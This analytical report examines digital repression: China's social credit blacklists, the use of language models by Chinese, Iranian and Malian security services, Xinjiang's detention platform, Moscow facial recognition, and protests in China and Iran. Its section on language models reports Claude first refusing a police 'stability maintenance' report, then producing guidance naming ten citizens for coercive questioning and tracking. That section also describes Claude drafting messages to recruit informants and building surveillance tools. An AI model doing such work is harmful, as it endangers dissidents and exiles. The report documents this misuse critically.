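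Ignorance of the system's repressive uses explains part of the approval. In the experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao, with 750 students in three regions of China, learning about these uses reduced support. Reading that social credit helped maintain social order did not increase support, perhaps because the students had already heard that message many times. In a separate survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more. This does not prove that state media changed their minds, because people who trust the government may also prefer its news.

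Officials argue that society needs protection from itself. In *Protecting society from itself* (University of Vienna, 2026), Christoph Steinhardt and Christian Göbel studied how Chinese social media users responded to this argument. They concluded that the state had some success in presenting its deeper reach into people's lives as a defence against a society without norms. This fits the 2014 outline, which gives far more space to fraud and fake goods than to politics.

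Researchers know less about whether the blacklists change behaviour. *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (Engelmann et al., 2019) analysed 194,829 records from Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports about individuals from Credit China. Most entries about bad behaviour detailed what someone had done and how they were punished, while entries about good behaviour were much vaguer. Readers of the website would therefore learn what to avoid more easily than what to do, and most of what they had to avoid was already illegal. The study examined what the authorities published, so it cannot show whether anyone read or acted on the entries.

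According to the government's National Public Credit Information Center, about 3.5 million people on the courts' blacklist had met their obligations by the end of 2018 under pressure from the penalties. That may be roughly true, since a travel ban gives debtors who can pay a strong reason to do so. But courts can also seize a debtor's savings or property, and some debtors would have paid anyway. To isolate the blacklist's effect, researchers would need to compare listed debtors with similar debtors who were not listed.

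### Political uses

The court blacklist has included critics of the government. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, discovered in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket, because a court had put him on the list after he lost a defamation case. That year Human Rights Watch described the similar case of Li Xiaolin, a lawyer who had apologized after losing a defamation suit. The court considered his apology insincere and blacklisted him.

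A lawsuit and a judgment were enough to stop both men from buying tickets, and nobody had to classify them as opponents of the party. The ticketing system blocked them as it would any other debtors. This makes the blacklist useful for repression in a country where the party controls the courts. It also makes political cases hard to find, because on paper they look like private disputes. In Xu's theory, this is targeted repression, and it uses almost no police resources.

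The schemes also apply to companies. In 2018 China's aviation regulator told foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a country, and warned that it would otherwise record serious dishonesty in their credit files. Most complied, but they had a lot of Chinese business to lose, so the credit record was probably only part of the threat.

The national catalogue leaves room for political uses. It still includes an internet blacklist, which the police run with the internet, industry and press authorities. The only legal basis given for this blacklist is the 2014 outline, which lists spreading rumours as a reason for blacklisting. The catalogue also allows credit records to include administrative penalties in general. Chinese police can detain people for up to 15 days without trial for disturbing public order, so a penalty for taking part in a protest could end up in a credit record. *From datafication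 to data state* argues more broadly that the system aims to evaluate and intervene in every part of life that matters to the state, including morality and politics.

The Chinese state has stronger tools than the blacklist for dealing with people it considers dangerous. Police held Liu Hu for almost a year from 2013, before he was on the blacklist. Police can also track petitioners through the Golden Shield databases, which are separate from the social credit system. The blacklist is more useful against people the authorities want to hinder but not imprison.

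Nobody seems to have counted the journalists and activists on the blacklist. They are almost certainly a tiny share of the more than eight million people listed, but that share is a poor measure of their importance, because targeted repression needs few targets. A better test would be whether critics who lose a lawsuit are more likely to be blacklisted than other people with similar judgments against them.

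### Where the story of a single score came from

Foreign reports that a national score would track every citizen from 2020 merged three separate things: the 2020 deadline in the State Council's outline, the number and algorithm from Sesame Credit, and the points for good and bad behaviour from cities such as Rongcheng.

Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), citing *Wired UK*, reported that the State Council would launch a "trust score" system for citizens in 2020, and quoted a line from the outline about creating a climate of opinion in which keeping trust is glorious. That line is about propaganda, not scores. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese regulations, objected to such reports in *China through a glass, darkly* (2017) and has corrected them many times since.

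The Chinese government made its social credit schemes easier to misunderstand. In its outline, it promised records on everyone and penalties at every step, in language that sounds sinister in translation. China also used facial recognition cameras, and a reader who saw reports about both could easily make the mistake of assuming that the cameras supplied data for the score.

The error persists in recent research. *The Exportation of the People's Republic of China's Surveillance* (Sánchez Chumpitaz and Abarca Del Carpio, 2025) presents social credit as a foundation of an AI-based model of state control. Sania and colleagues list it as an example of an AI mass surveillance system and say that it classifies large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring". They support this with a single citation in their literature review, and social credit is not one of the six systems they investigated in detail.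 Carrozza and colleagues write more cautiously that it "tracks behaviour across domains", which is true of fines and judgments but suggests something closer to constant observation. Even Engelmann and colleagues, whose data consisted of blacklists and honours, introduced it as a future nationwide scoring system.

Popular accounts go much further. In September 2026 the Ukrainian television channel 2+2 broadcast a report by Yevheniia Nesterenko (2026), *China, where even the rubbish bins watch you*, in which cameras, bank transactions and online activity feed one giant database that rates every citizen around the clock. According to the report, jaywalking or playing too many video games lowers the rating, and people with low ratings can't buy train tickets. Almost every detail has a real source. The train bans come from the courts, for example, and the claim about video games probably comes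 from a Sesame Credit manager's remark in 2015 that someone who played for ten hours a day would seem idle.

Lawmakers have responded to the same image. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law would have prohibited social scoring, and *Social Credit System in China* (Kuo, 2024) examines what the Chinese system consists of in response to that proposal. The ban is now law, and it may still be sensible because a government could build such a score. But most of China's system would fall outside a ban on AI scoring, because a court can blacklist a journalist without using AI.

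China could still move closer to the popular image of social credit. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, warned in October 2026 that AI could turn social ratings into a tool for monitoring behaviour (IANS, *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns*, 2026). Lin also noted that only a limited number of cities rate their residents. One of his examples is a platform in Anhui province that combines official databases to find poor households that need welfare. Similar software could also search for people who share other characteristics. The national catalogue would bar officials from adding most of that information to a credit record, but a new party policy document could change the catalogue.

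## What language models add to censorship and police monitoring

The causal studies of digital repression don't cover language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They examine police purchases and arrests from before 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their results don't carry over to language models either, because facial recognition identifies people by their faces, while language models work mainly with text. They can sort, summarize and translate posts, and write replies. Evidence about these uses comes mostly from leaks and from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. It is fairly good evidence of what officials are trying to do, but much weaker evidence of whether it works.

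### What censors did by hand

Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies do much of the censoring. They use the keyword filters and human reviewers described earlier, and contractors do some of the work. In early 2025, analysts at the security firm SentinelOne studied more than 7,000 lines of leaked work logs and code from TopSec, a Chinese cybersecurity company. They concluded that TopSec was probably helping to moderate content for censorship (reported in The Washington Times, 2025). That finding is about web monitoring in general, not language models.

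A related industry, "public opinion monitoring", employs tens of thousands of people to track online discussion. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), they struggled to keep up with the volume manually.

Indirect criticism is especially laborious to find. If someone posts a story about an emperor who punished every adviser who brought him bad news, a keyword search won't identify it as criticism, so a reviewer has to decide whether the emperor stands for a living leader. A language model can make that guess for every post with little human labor, though it will also flag some posts that are only about history.

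Someone in China has been preparing a language model for this task. A security researcher known as NetAskari found an unsecured database, on a server owned by the Chinese company Baidu, with 133,000 examples of content for the model to evaluate. The technology news site TechCrunch reported that the instructions cover Taiwanese politics, military movements and all political satire, including historical analogies about "current political figures".

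Nobody has identified the creators. According to vpnMentor, the newest entries date from December 2024, and the data is labeled as being for "public opinion work", a term associated with censorship. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at Berkeley who examined the data, called it clear evidence that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. That is a claim about intent, and the leak doesn't show which platform, if any, used the system or whether it caught more than the reviewers had.

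### Police monitoring in China

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published most of the known cases of police use of language models. OpenAI described a Chinese monitoring tool in February 2025. The company reported more cases in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its model Claude and adds cases from Iran and Mali.

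These cases differ in how strong the evidence is. Some users only proposed a tool, which shows intention. Others worked on a prototype that nobody is known to have used, and some deployed a tool on real people. Showing that a tool had an effect would require evidence that the people targeted then behaved differently, or that police caught people they would otherwise have missed.

| Case | Reported by | Furthest stage shown |
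|---|---|---|
| "Qianyue" social media monitor, China | OpenAI | Prototype |
| Warning system for travel by Uyghurs | OpenAI | Intention |
| Monitoring of "key persons", China | OpenAI | Intention |
| Daily police and state security reports, China | Anthropic | Deployment |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Anthropic | Deployment |
| "Arman" files in Iran | Anthropic | Deployment |
| Profiles of users in Iran and the Gulf | Anthropic | Prototype |
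| Recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Anthropic | Deployment |
| Harassment of Chinese exiles | OpenAI | Deployment, though only the operators' own reports mention AI |

The monitoring cases OpenAI reported are mostly plans and sales pitches. The people behind the Qianyue "public opinion assistant" used ChatGPT to debug code and write promotional material, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its models. Another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The Golden Shield could already do much the same for petitioners, so this system might have needed little AI, though OpenAI could not tell what technology the user had in mind. In the "key persons" case, ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data.

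Anthropic's evidence is stronger because the users were doing routine work. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. It was also testing a dashboard for domestic monitoring. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad, and wrote a manual for the procedure, which suggests it meant to keep producing them.

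The case closest to actual repression involved a student at a police academy. Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. But it later produced guidance that named 10 private citizens and covered stopping people from petitioning, summoning them for coercive questioning and watching their movements. Anthropic does not report that this guidance was acted on by the police, who may never have seen it, since the user was a student.

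Some of these operations were small. A contractor that probably worked for government clients used Claude to process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, few enough for one person to read. The model helped by rewriting the news in official language and formatting it as a briefing.

The largest labour saving Anthropic describes was in an intelligence unit for religious affairs. The unit once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. But it is hard to judge how much labour Claude saved, because Anthropic's detailed account describes one operator doing a team's work and gives no earlier staff numbers.

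Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news site Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). He said officials are automating "parts of the job".

How much a language model helps the police depends on what limited them before. Suppose a city's residents write a million posts a day, 1,000 of them seriously critical of the government, and 100 analysts can each read 200 posts a day. If the analysts choose posts at random, they read 2% of the total and find about 20 critical ones. If a model first picks out the 20,000 most suspicious posts, and these include 80% of the critical ones, the same analysts find 800. The real gain would be smaller, because keyword searches already worked better than random reading. The police would also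 have many more people to visit, which would still take officers' time.

A language model also needs data that identifies people. Two users whom OpenAI linked to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT who funded a critical account on X and who had organized a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave them only public information, which didn't include the answers. Police can combine a model's output with their own records, so language models probably add most where the state already collects a lot of data on people.

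### Building the tools in Mali and Iran

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them. An official can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model. The consultant designed the system to avoid Malian rules that require a court order for some of these records.

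Banning the consultant's account did not stop the platform, because it runs other models on local computers. Anthropic reports that the platform is in use but does not say whom the government has watched or arrested with it. Malian security services were already detaining opposition figures and journalists, so future arrests alone will not show that the platform made a difference.

Intercepting phone calls does not require AI. In this case the language model mostly replaced the engineers and, to a lesser extent, the analysts who would have written the dossiers. Governments that lack engineers have usually had to import surveillance systems, and the trade data described earlier include those imports. If one consultant can now build a system domestically, import figures will omit a growing share of the surveillance systems governments acquire.

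Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units added to a central system called Arman. Its file on a person included their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action". One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other released a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users.

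The first unit belonged to an organization that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day. In a country of roughly 90 million people, this is targeted rather than mass surveillance. There is no figure for how many people the organization profiled before it had Claude.

Private companies are developing similar products. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account whose operator was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or someone acting for it. The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake social media profiles. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the profiles.

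### Exiles

Governments also use digital tools to watch, threaten and silence critics who live abroad. ECNL (2026), a European organization that works on civil society law, calls this digital transnational repression and notes that it lets states pressure them without sending security forces. Language is a bigger obstacle to monitoring abroad than at home, because exiles and the people around them may write in languages that the police don't read.

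In one operation, a user whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government sought information about Uyghur units in the new Syrian army but knew no Arabic. The user had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to find people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude then drafted messages to possible informants in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they arrived. The user offered money for reports on the units. Anthropic describes only attempted recruitment, and has low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

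Besides soldiers, who are an obvious target for an intelligence service, the same user watched Uyghur journalists in exile and planned a campaign to discredit them. In a separate operation, the state security bureau that wrote the manual asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

Such details could help someone follow or attack a protester. But Anthropic's report doesn't prove that this scouting led to physical attacks, according to a Chinese-language summary (*生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應*, 2026) of Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen's *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026).

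The most extensive description of harassment comes from status reports that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish. The reports describe "cyber special operations" involving 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died and supported it with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. They also claimed to have posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic.

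AI's role here is uncertain. According to the reports, the operators ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers for monitoring, profiling and translation, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Many of the tactics need only people with time, and the use of 300 operators in one province suggests that people still did much of the work.

Pressuring exiles through their relatives is an old method that needs no AI. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries who had been targeted by repression. According to CIVICUS Lens, a site run by a civil society alliance, half said the authorities had questioned or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad. AI could help police recognize a protester that quickly, but the threat works because the police can reach the family.

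### Propaganda

Language models make propaganda easier to write, but they don't give it an audience. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular was viewed more than 150,000 times on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular was viewed 57 times on an account with 827. Because the same model wrote the tweets at the same time, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, though the difference in views is very large.

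Anthropic found that most of the content from the influence operations it examined drew little or no genuine engagement. The content reached the widest audience where state media distributed it, including on radio and television. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-run operation used Claude to write pro-government material for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had founded in 2017.

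Dictatorships that control domestic television already have an audience and writers. A language model would save them money and could tailor messages to many groups at once, which a newsroom can't easily do. Almost all the published cases concern propaganda for foreign audiences, so they provide little evidence about whether tailored messages would make citizens at home more loyal.

### What is known about effects

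None of these company reports compares places or people monitored with AI to similar ones that weren't, so they contain no estimates like those for facial recognition in Chinese prefectures. The closest they come is the information on the "cyber special operations", which is mixed.

The operators reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. They were writing for superiors and had a reason to exaggerate, but OpenAI could check a few of their claims. They said they had got the X account of the dissident Hui Bo restricted by filing thousands of complaints, and the account was restricted in November 2025. But it was still active, as was the account of Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", who publishes protest footage and censored news from China. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300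 shares or comments.

Low engagement is a fair sign that propaganda has failed but a poor sign that harassment has, because a message meant to frighten one exile only has to reach that person. Pundyk and her colleagues had earlier interviewed people who received digital threats and found fear, isolation, self-censorship and withdrawal from activism. Those interviews are evidence that digital threats can work, but they don't isolate what AI adds.

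The published cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and it can detect misuse only of its own models, not of models that officials run on their own computers. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans blocked them. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so open models can probably do much of the same work. Police use is therefore likely to be more common than these reports suggest, and may be more advanced.

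### Censored data and the state's own models

Censorship may make a government's own models less useful. Amed and Knockel (2025) warn in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce output that agrees with the state. Chinese companies also train their chatbots to avoid forbidden answers. The government wants citizens to get these censored responses, but an official who asks what people think of a new policy may also get an overly favorable answer.

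Suppose 1,000 people each post once about a policy, and 300 of the posts are angry. If censors delete 270 of the angry posts, 730 posts remain, of which 30 are angry. A model that estimates discontent from only the remaining posts will put it at about 4%, when the true figure is 30%.

The government can correct much of this error if the censors keep the posts they delete and train the model on them. The leaked dataset suggests that somebody is already collecting examples of sensitive content. Censored training data should therefore be a smaller problem for finding forbidden posts than for judging public opinion, because neither an archive nor a better model can recover the posts that people were too frightened to write. This is Yang's objection from the first section.

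Officials also bias the results themselves. The contractor who processed foreign news told Claude to put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations", and the state security bureau's briefings labelled major human rights organizations as hostile forces. A superior who reads such a briefing learns who is criticizing the government, but not whether the criticism is justified. Human analysts probably wrote the same way, so the model may not have made this problem worse, but it lets the bureau produce more of these briefings.

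Citizens can use the technology too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) counts AI among the causes of a recent rise in digital repression scores, but argues that the same technologies help people organize and expose corrupt officials. The examples in its introduction involve smartphones, social media and channels outside state-controlled media, so they are weak evidence about language models. A language model could help activists search leaked documents or translate testimony, but activists have no police database to combine with it.

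Opposition groups may also use these tools much as a security service would. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government. Its members used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, and collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, including by their arrest history.

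## What recent uprisings and crackdowns show

Digital surveillance helped officials choose whom to detain in Xinjiang and helped police find individuals in Moscow, but it did not prevent nationwide protests in China in 2022 or an uprising in Iran in January 2026. Such cases are good evidence of how police use the technology, which the statistical studies mostly can't show, but much weaker evidence of how much protest it prevents.

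The same four questions apply to each case:

| Case | What technology was in place? | What did it do? | What else did the state use? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, from 2016 | Police data platform, cameras, phone checks | Produced lists of people to investigate | Checkpoints, police stations, camps, prisons | Tight control continues |
| Moscow, from 2019 | Facial recognition, especially in the metro | Helped police find particular people | Fines, arrests, long prison sentences | Government stayed in power |
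| China, 2022 | Health codes, cameras, censorship | Restricted some protesters' travel, but did not stop mass protest | Lockdowns, later detentions | Government eased its covid policy and stayed in power |
| Iran, 2022–2026 | Cameras that enforce the dress code | Detected women without a hijab | Live ammunition, militias, an internet shutdown | Regime survived the uprising |
| Bangladesh, 2024, and Nepal, 2025 | Extent of surveillance AI unclear | Unclear | An internet shutdown in Bangladesh, a social media ban in Nepal | Both leaders lost office |

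### Lists and camps in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in far western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Repression there increased sharply after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Officials later held an estimated one million people in "political education" camps.

In Xinjiang, a police data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped the authorities decide whom to send to detention camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how the system worked, based on a copy of the app that officers used. Officers entered personal details into the app, such as the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres, and the platform linked these to the person's national identity number. It also drew on electricity records and the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles.

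When the platform flagged something as abnormal, it alerted officials, who had to investigate and report back through the app. Someone could trigger an alert by using a phone registered to another person, consuming an unusual amount of electricity or leaving their home area without permission. Officers also had to investigate people whose relatives had got new phone numbers. Officials then decided whether to detain the people investigated.

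It isn't clear how much of this relied on AI. Software can find a phone registered in the wrong name by comparing two lists, much as the Golden Shield did with petitioners and train tickets. Human Rights Watch did not connect to the platform's servers, so its analysis covers what officers had to collect and check, but not how the central software weighed the information.

A leaked document, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), describes a platform that attached tags to people. Officials were supposed to choose a punishment based on how harmful the tags were, and to be harsher when one person, or members of the same group, had several. A simple points system could apply both rules.

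The bulletin also records what happened to the people on the lists. In the week of 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang:

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
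| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |

These categories fall about 400 short of the total, and some of the bulletin's figures for individual prefectures don't add up either. The Chinese government denied that any orders for "detention camps" existed, but according to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the leak, linguists and other experts verified the documents.

Nearly two-thirds of the people flagged went to a camp, apparently within days. Only 3% became criminal suspects, which suggests that officials rarely had evidence of a crime.

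A second leak shows why people came under suspicion. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the same four prefectures. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. Others had studied the Quran without permission, travelled to another part of China or repeatedly switched off their phones. Some were listed simply for being "generally untrustworthy" or for having been born after 1980.

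The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the detainees, and about four in five of those were on the list because of something a relative or another detainee had done. The remaining roughly 40 people, or 2% of the list, had themselves downloaded or shared forbidden material. The authorities accused no one in this category of violence.

Some of the information can't have come from sensors. One man's offence was having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Officials must have learned this from old files, neighbours or questioning, so the platform was partly a way of organizing what people had told the police.

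### Quotas and manpower

The platform did not determine how many people went to the camps. An official who had worked with it told Human Rights Watch that local areas had arrest quotas, and that officers began to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. If a district must detain 500 people, a better list may change who is detained, but it won't reduce the number.

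The same official said that the checks later became perfunctory. If the system had lost track of a villager, officers would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. There were too many alerts to investigate properly. This is one person's account, but the bulletin describes officials having similar trouble with people who had moved away, phones registered in false names and identity documents that belonged to the dead.

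Xinjiang also hired many more police. Zenz (2018), in testimony to the US Congress based on research with James Leibold, counted 100,680 security jobs that the region advertised in Chen's first year, compared with 64,505 in the previous ten years combined. Most of the new jobs were for assistant police, who patrolled the streets and staffed checkpoints and small "convenience police stations". The region had built or renovated about 7,300 of these stations by March 2017, and the centres of Urumqi and Kashgar had one every 300 to 500 metres.

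Some of the advertised police posts may not have been filled, but even if Xinjiang filled only three-quarters of them, it would still have had more than twice as many police per person as China as a whole. Zenz and Leibold concluded that officials had overstated the capabilities of digital policing. People still watched the video, checked identity cards and searched phones. In Urumqi, about 1,000 staff monitored 160,000 cameras around the clock, or 160 cameras each even if all of them had been on duty at once.

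That research ends in 2017, and the balance between people and software may have changed since then. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and corporate records to examine surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and finds that police bureaus were buying biometric systems that use AI. Like other procurement records, these don't show how well the systems work.

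The technology probably made an important economic difference, because it let the state restrict the people it distrusted without stopping everyone else from going to work. Under Mao Zedong, the police could detain anyone who left their registered area, which would ruin an economy that depends on workers who move. Human Rights Watch describes how the platform and the checkpoints worked together as a series of filters, letting some people travel freely while preventing others from leaving their home area, entering public places or going abroad.

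Xinjiang fits poorly with Xu's theory that better information leads to targeted repression. The authorities had more information about people there than almost anywhere else in China, and they may have detained one in 13 Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Xu assumes that a ruler wants to find a few organizers, but in Xinjiang the government seems to have treated much of the population as a threat, so more information gave it more reasons to detain people.

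The government's control has lasted. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in August that some camps appeared to have closed, but that hundreds of thousands of people remained in prison and mass surveillance continued. Nobody can say how much of this control depends on the platform. A government willing to imprison so many people and put police stations on every other street might have suppressed protest without the platform.

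### Facial recognition in Moscow

Moscow police have used surveillance AI more narrowly, mainly to identify and find particular people. The city had about 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition in September 2017 and about 175,000 three years later, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The judgment is unusually useful because it reconstructs from police files how officers found one protester.

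On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The next day, police monitoring the internet found a photograph of Glukhin and took screenshots of more pictures and a video from a public Telegram channel. By 26 August they had his name and address. They watched recordings from metro cameras on 27 August and arrested him at a metro station on 30 August. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a demonstration that involved a "quickly (de)assembled object".

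In their reports, the police said only that they had identified Glukhin through "operational-search activities", but he said that officers told him the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him. The court found that the police had used the technology to identify, locate and arrest him. It ruled that they had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and warned that such use could discourage other people from protesting.

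Police files show that Glukhin finished his demonstration without interruption and that officers learned about it from Telegram, not from the metro's cameras. The metro's system then helped them find him. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, write instead that the system identified him during the demonstration.

Russian police were already arresting people after protests in 2018, when OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression, counted 219 such detentions across 39 regions, usually of one or two people per event. The practice became more common in 2020, during protests in the Khabarovsk region over the arrest of its governor. Police there detained 121 people afterwards, almost twice as many as at the protests. Moscow's police adopted the practice in 2021. OVD-Info's counts include detentions that did not involve facial recognition, so they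 don't show how much the technology contributed.

Police who arrest people after a protest don't have to fight a crowd in front of journalists. Protesters who get home safely also can't be sure they have escaped arrest.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, police began using the metro cameras to detain people before a protest could take place. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, based on OVD-Info's data, counts at least 141 such cases that year. Eighty were on two public holidays, 37 on Victory Day and 43 on Russia's National Day. According to OVD-Info, police detained people on such days whether or not anyone had planned a protest.

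The evidence that facial recognition was responsible comes mostly from the police. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech* draws on interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera, the metro's system.

Police officers did not always know why they were stopping someone. Ivanov, a journalist, told IPI, a press freedom organization, that police held him for several hours although he had no criminal record and had not attended any recent protests. Police had detained him before, while he was covering an anti-war demonstration, and Sfera's picture of him came from a Telegram post about his release.

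Authorities can also reuse photographs they took for another purpose. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that the system wrongly flagged the activist Yulia Zhivtsova as due for military service. She believed it had used a picture that police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. Police released her but charged her with discrediting the army because of a "no to war" tattoo on her palm. More recently, a rights group told The Insider that the system was flagging conscripts who had appealed against their call-up, because enlistment offices had reported them as draft dodgers.

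The government has stayed in power, but facial recognition was only a small part of how it responded to opposition to the war. Spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army can bring up to 15 years in prison, which would deter many people even if Moscow had no cameras. But the figure of 141 detentions may understate the effect of facial recognition, because anyone who heard about them had a reason to avoid the metro on the day of a protest, or to stay at home.

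### Health codes and blank paper in China

China's government had far more surveillance technology in 2022 than in the years most of the causal studies cover. Even so, people protested across the country that November against its "zero covid" policy, and some made political demands.

The pandemic had given officials another tool, the health codes on people's phones. A code was green, yellow or red, and its colour could determine whether someone could travel, enter public places or leave home. In 2022, thousands of people were trying to recover their savings from rural banks in Henan province after a corruption scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest.

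This was targeted repression that required very few resources. Officials could stop someone hundreds of kilometres away without sending a police officer. They did not need AI, because they only had to change an entry in a database. The dispute continued, and depositors gathered in large numbers in Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, that July.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the episode damaged the system's authority by revealing that a supposedly medical code could serve political ends. That is plausible, since reading about such abuses reduced support for surveillance in Chen and Zhan's survey experiment. But nobody has shown that anger about the Henan codes led people to join the November protests.

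Those protests became known as the "White Paper" protests because people held up blank sheets of paper. A blank sheet contains no forbidden words, so a keyword filter has nothing to detect. It is also harder for the authorities to prosecute someone for holding one without embarrassment, since they have to explain why blank paper is an offense.

Cameras did not stop the crowds from forming, probably because the protests didn't depend on a few known organizers. Most people in China had experienced the same restrictions, and for many, hearing that others were protesting was enough to make them join. Identifying a city's ten most committed activists helps police when a protest depends on those ten, but much less when thousands of people with no record of activism go out on the same night.

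On 7 December the government announced its most extensive easing of covid restrictions since the pandemic began. The protests may have hastened the decision, but the policy was also heavily straining the economy and local officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the unrest to control enforced by AI. The lockdowns themselves seem a more likely cause, since people confined to their homes for weeks would probably have been angry even if the guards had used paper passes.

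The government detained or pressured some of the protesters while it relaxed the restrictions. As in Moscow, police could do this after the crowds had gone home. Cameras may have helped, but police can also find protesters from phone location records or by reading the messages on one detainee's phone, neither of which needs AI. The detentions alone therefore don't show what facial recognition contributed.

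The White Paper protests don't contradict *AI-tocracy*. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition made surges of local unrest smaller, not that it eliminated them, and their data end before the pandemic. But the protests suggest that findings about ordinary local disputes may not apply when people across a country share the same grievance.

### Cameras and gunfire in Iran

Protests swept Iran in 2022 after a young woman died in the custody of the morality police, who had detained her over the country's compulsory dress code. The government responded in part by installing street cameras that used AI to detect women not wearing the hijab. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women still went without it in public.

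That is a failure, because the cameras were meant to detect uncovered hair. It shows that detecting an offence does not end it. After a camera records a woman without a hijab, officials still have to fine her, seize her car or arrest her. If thousands of women break the rule every day, the government must either punish a great many people or let most of them go. Punishing them all risks starting the protests again.

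Protests that began in Iran in late December 2025 grew into a much larger uprising in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. They conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, rather than through technology.

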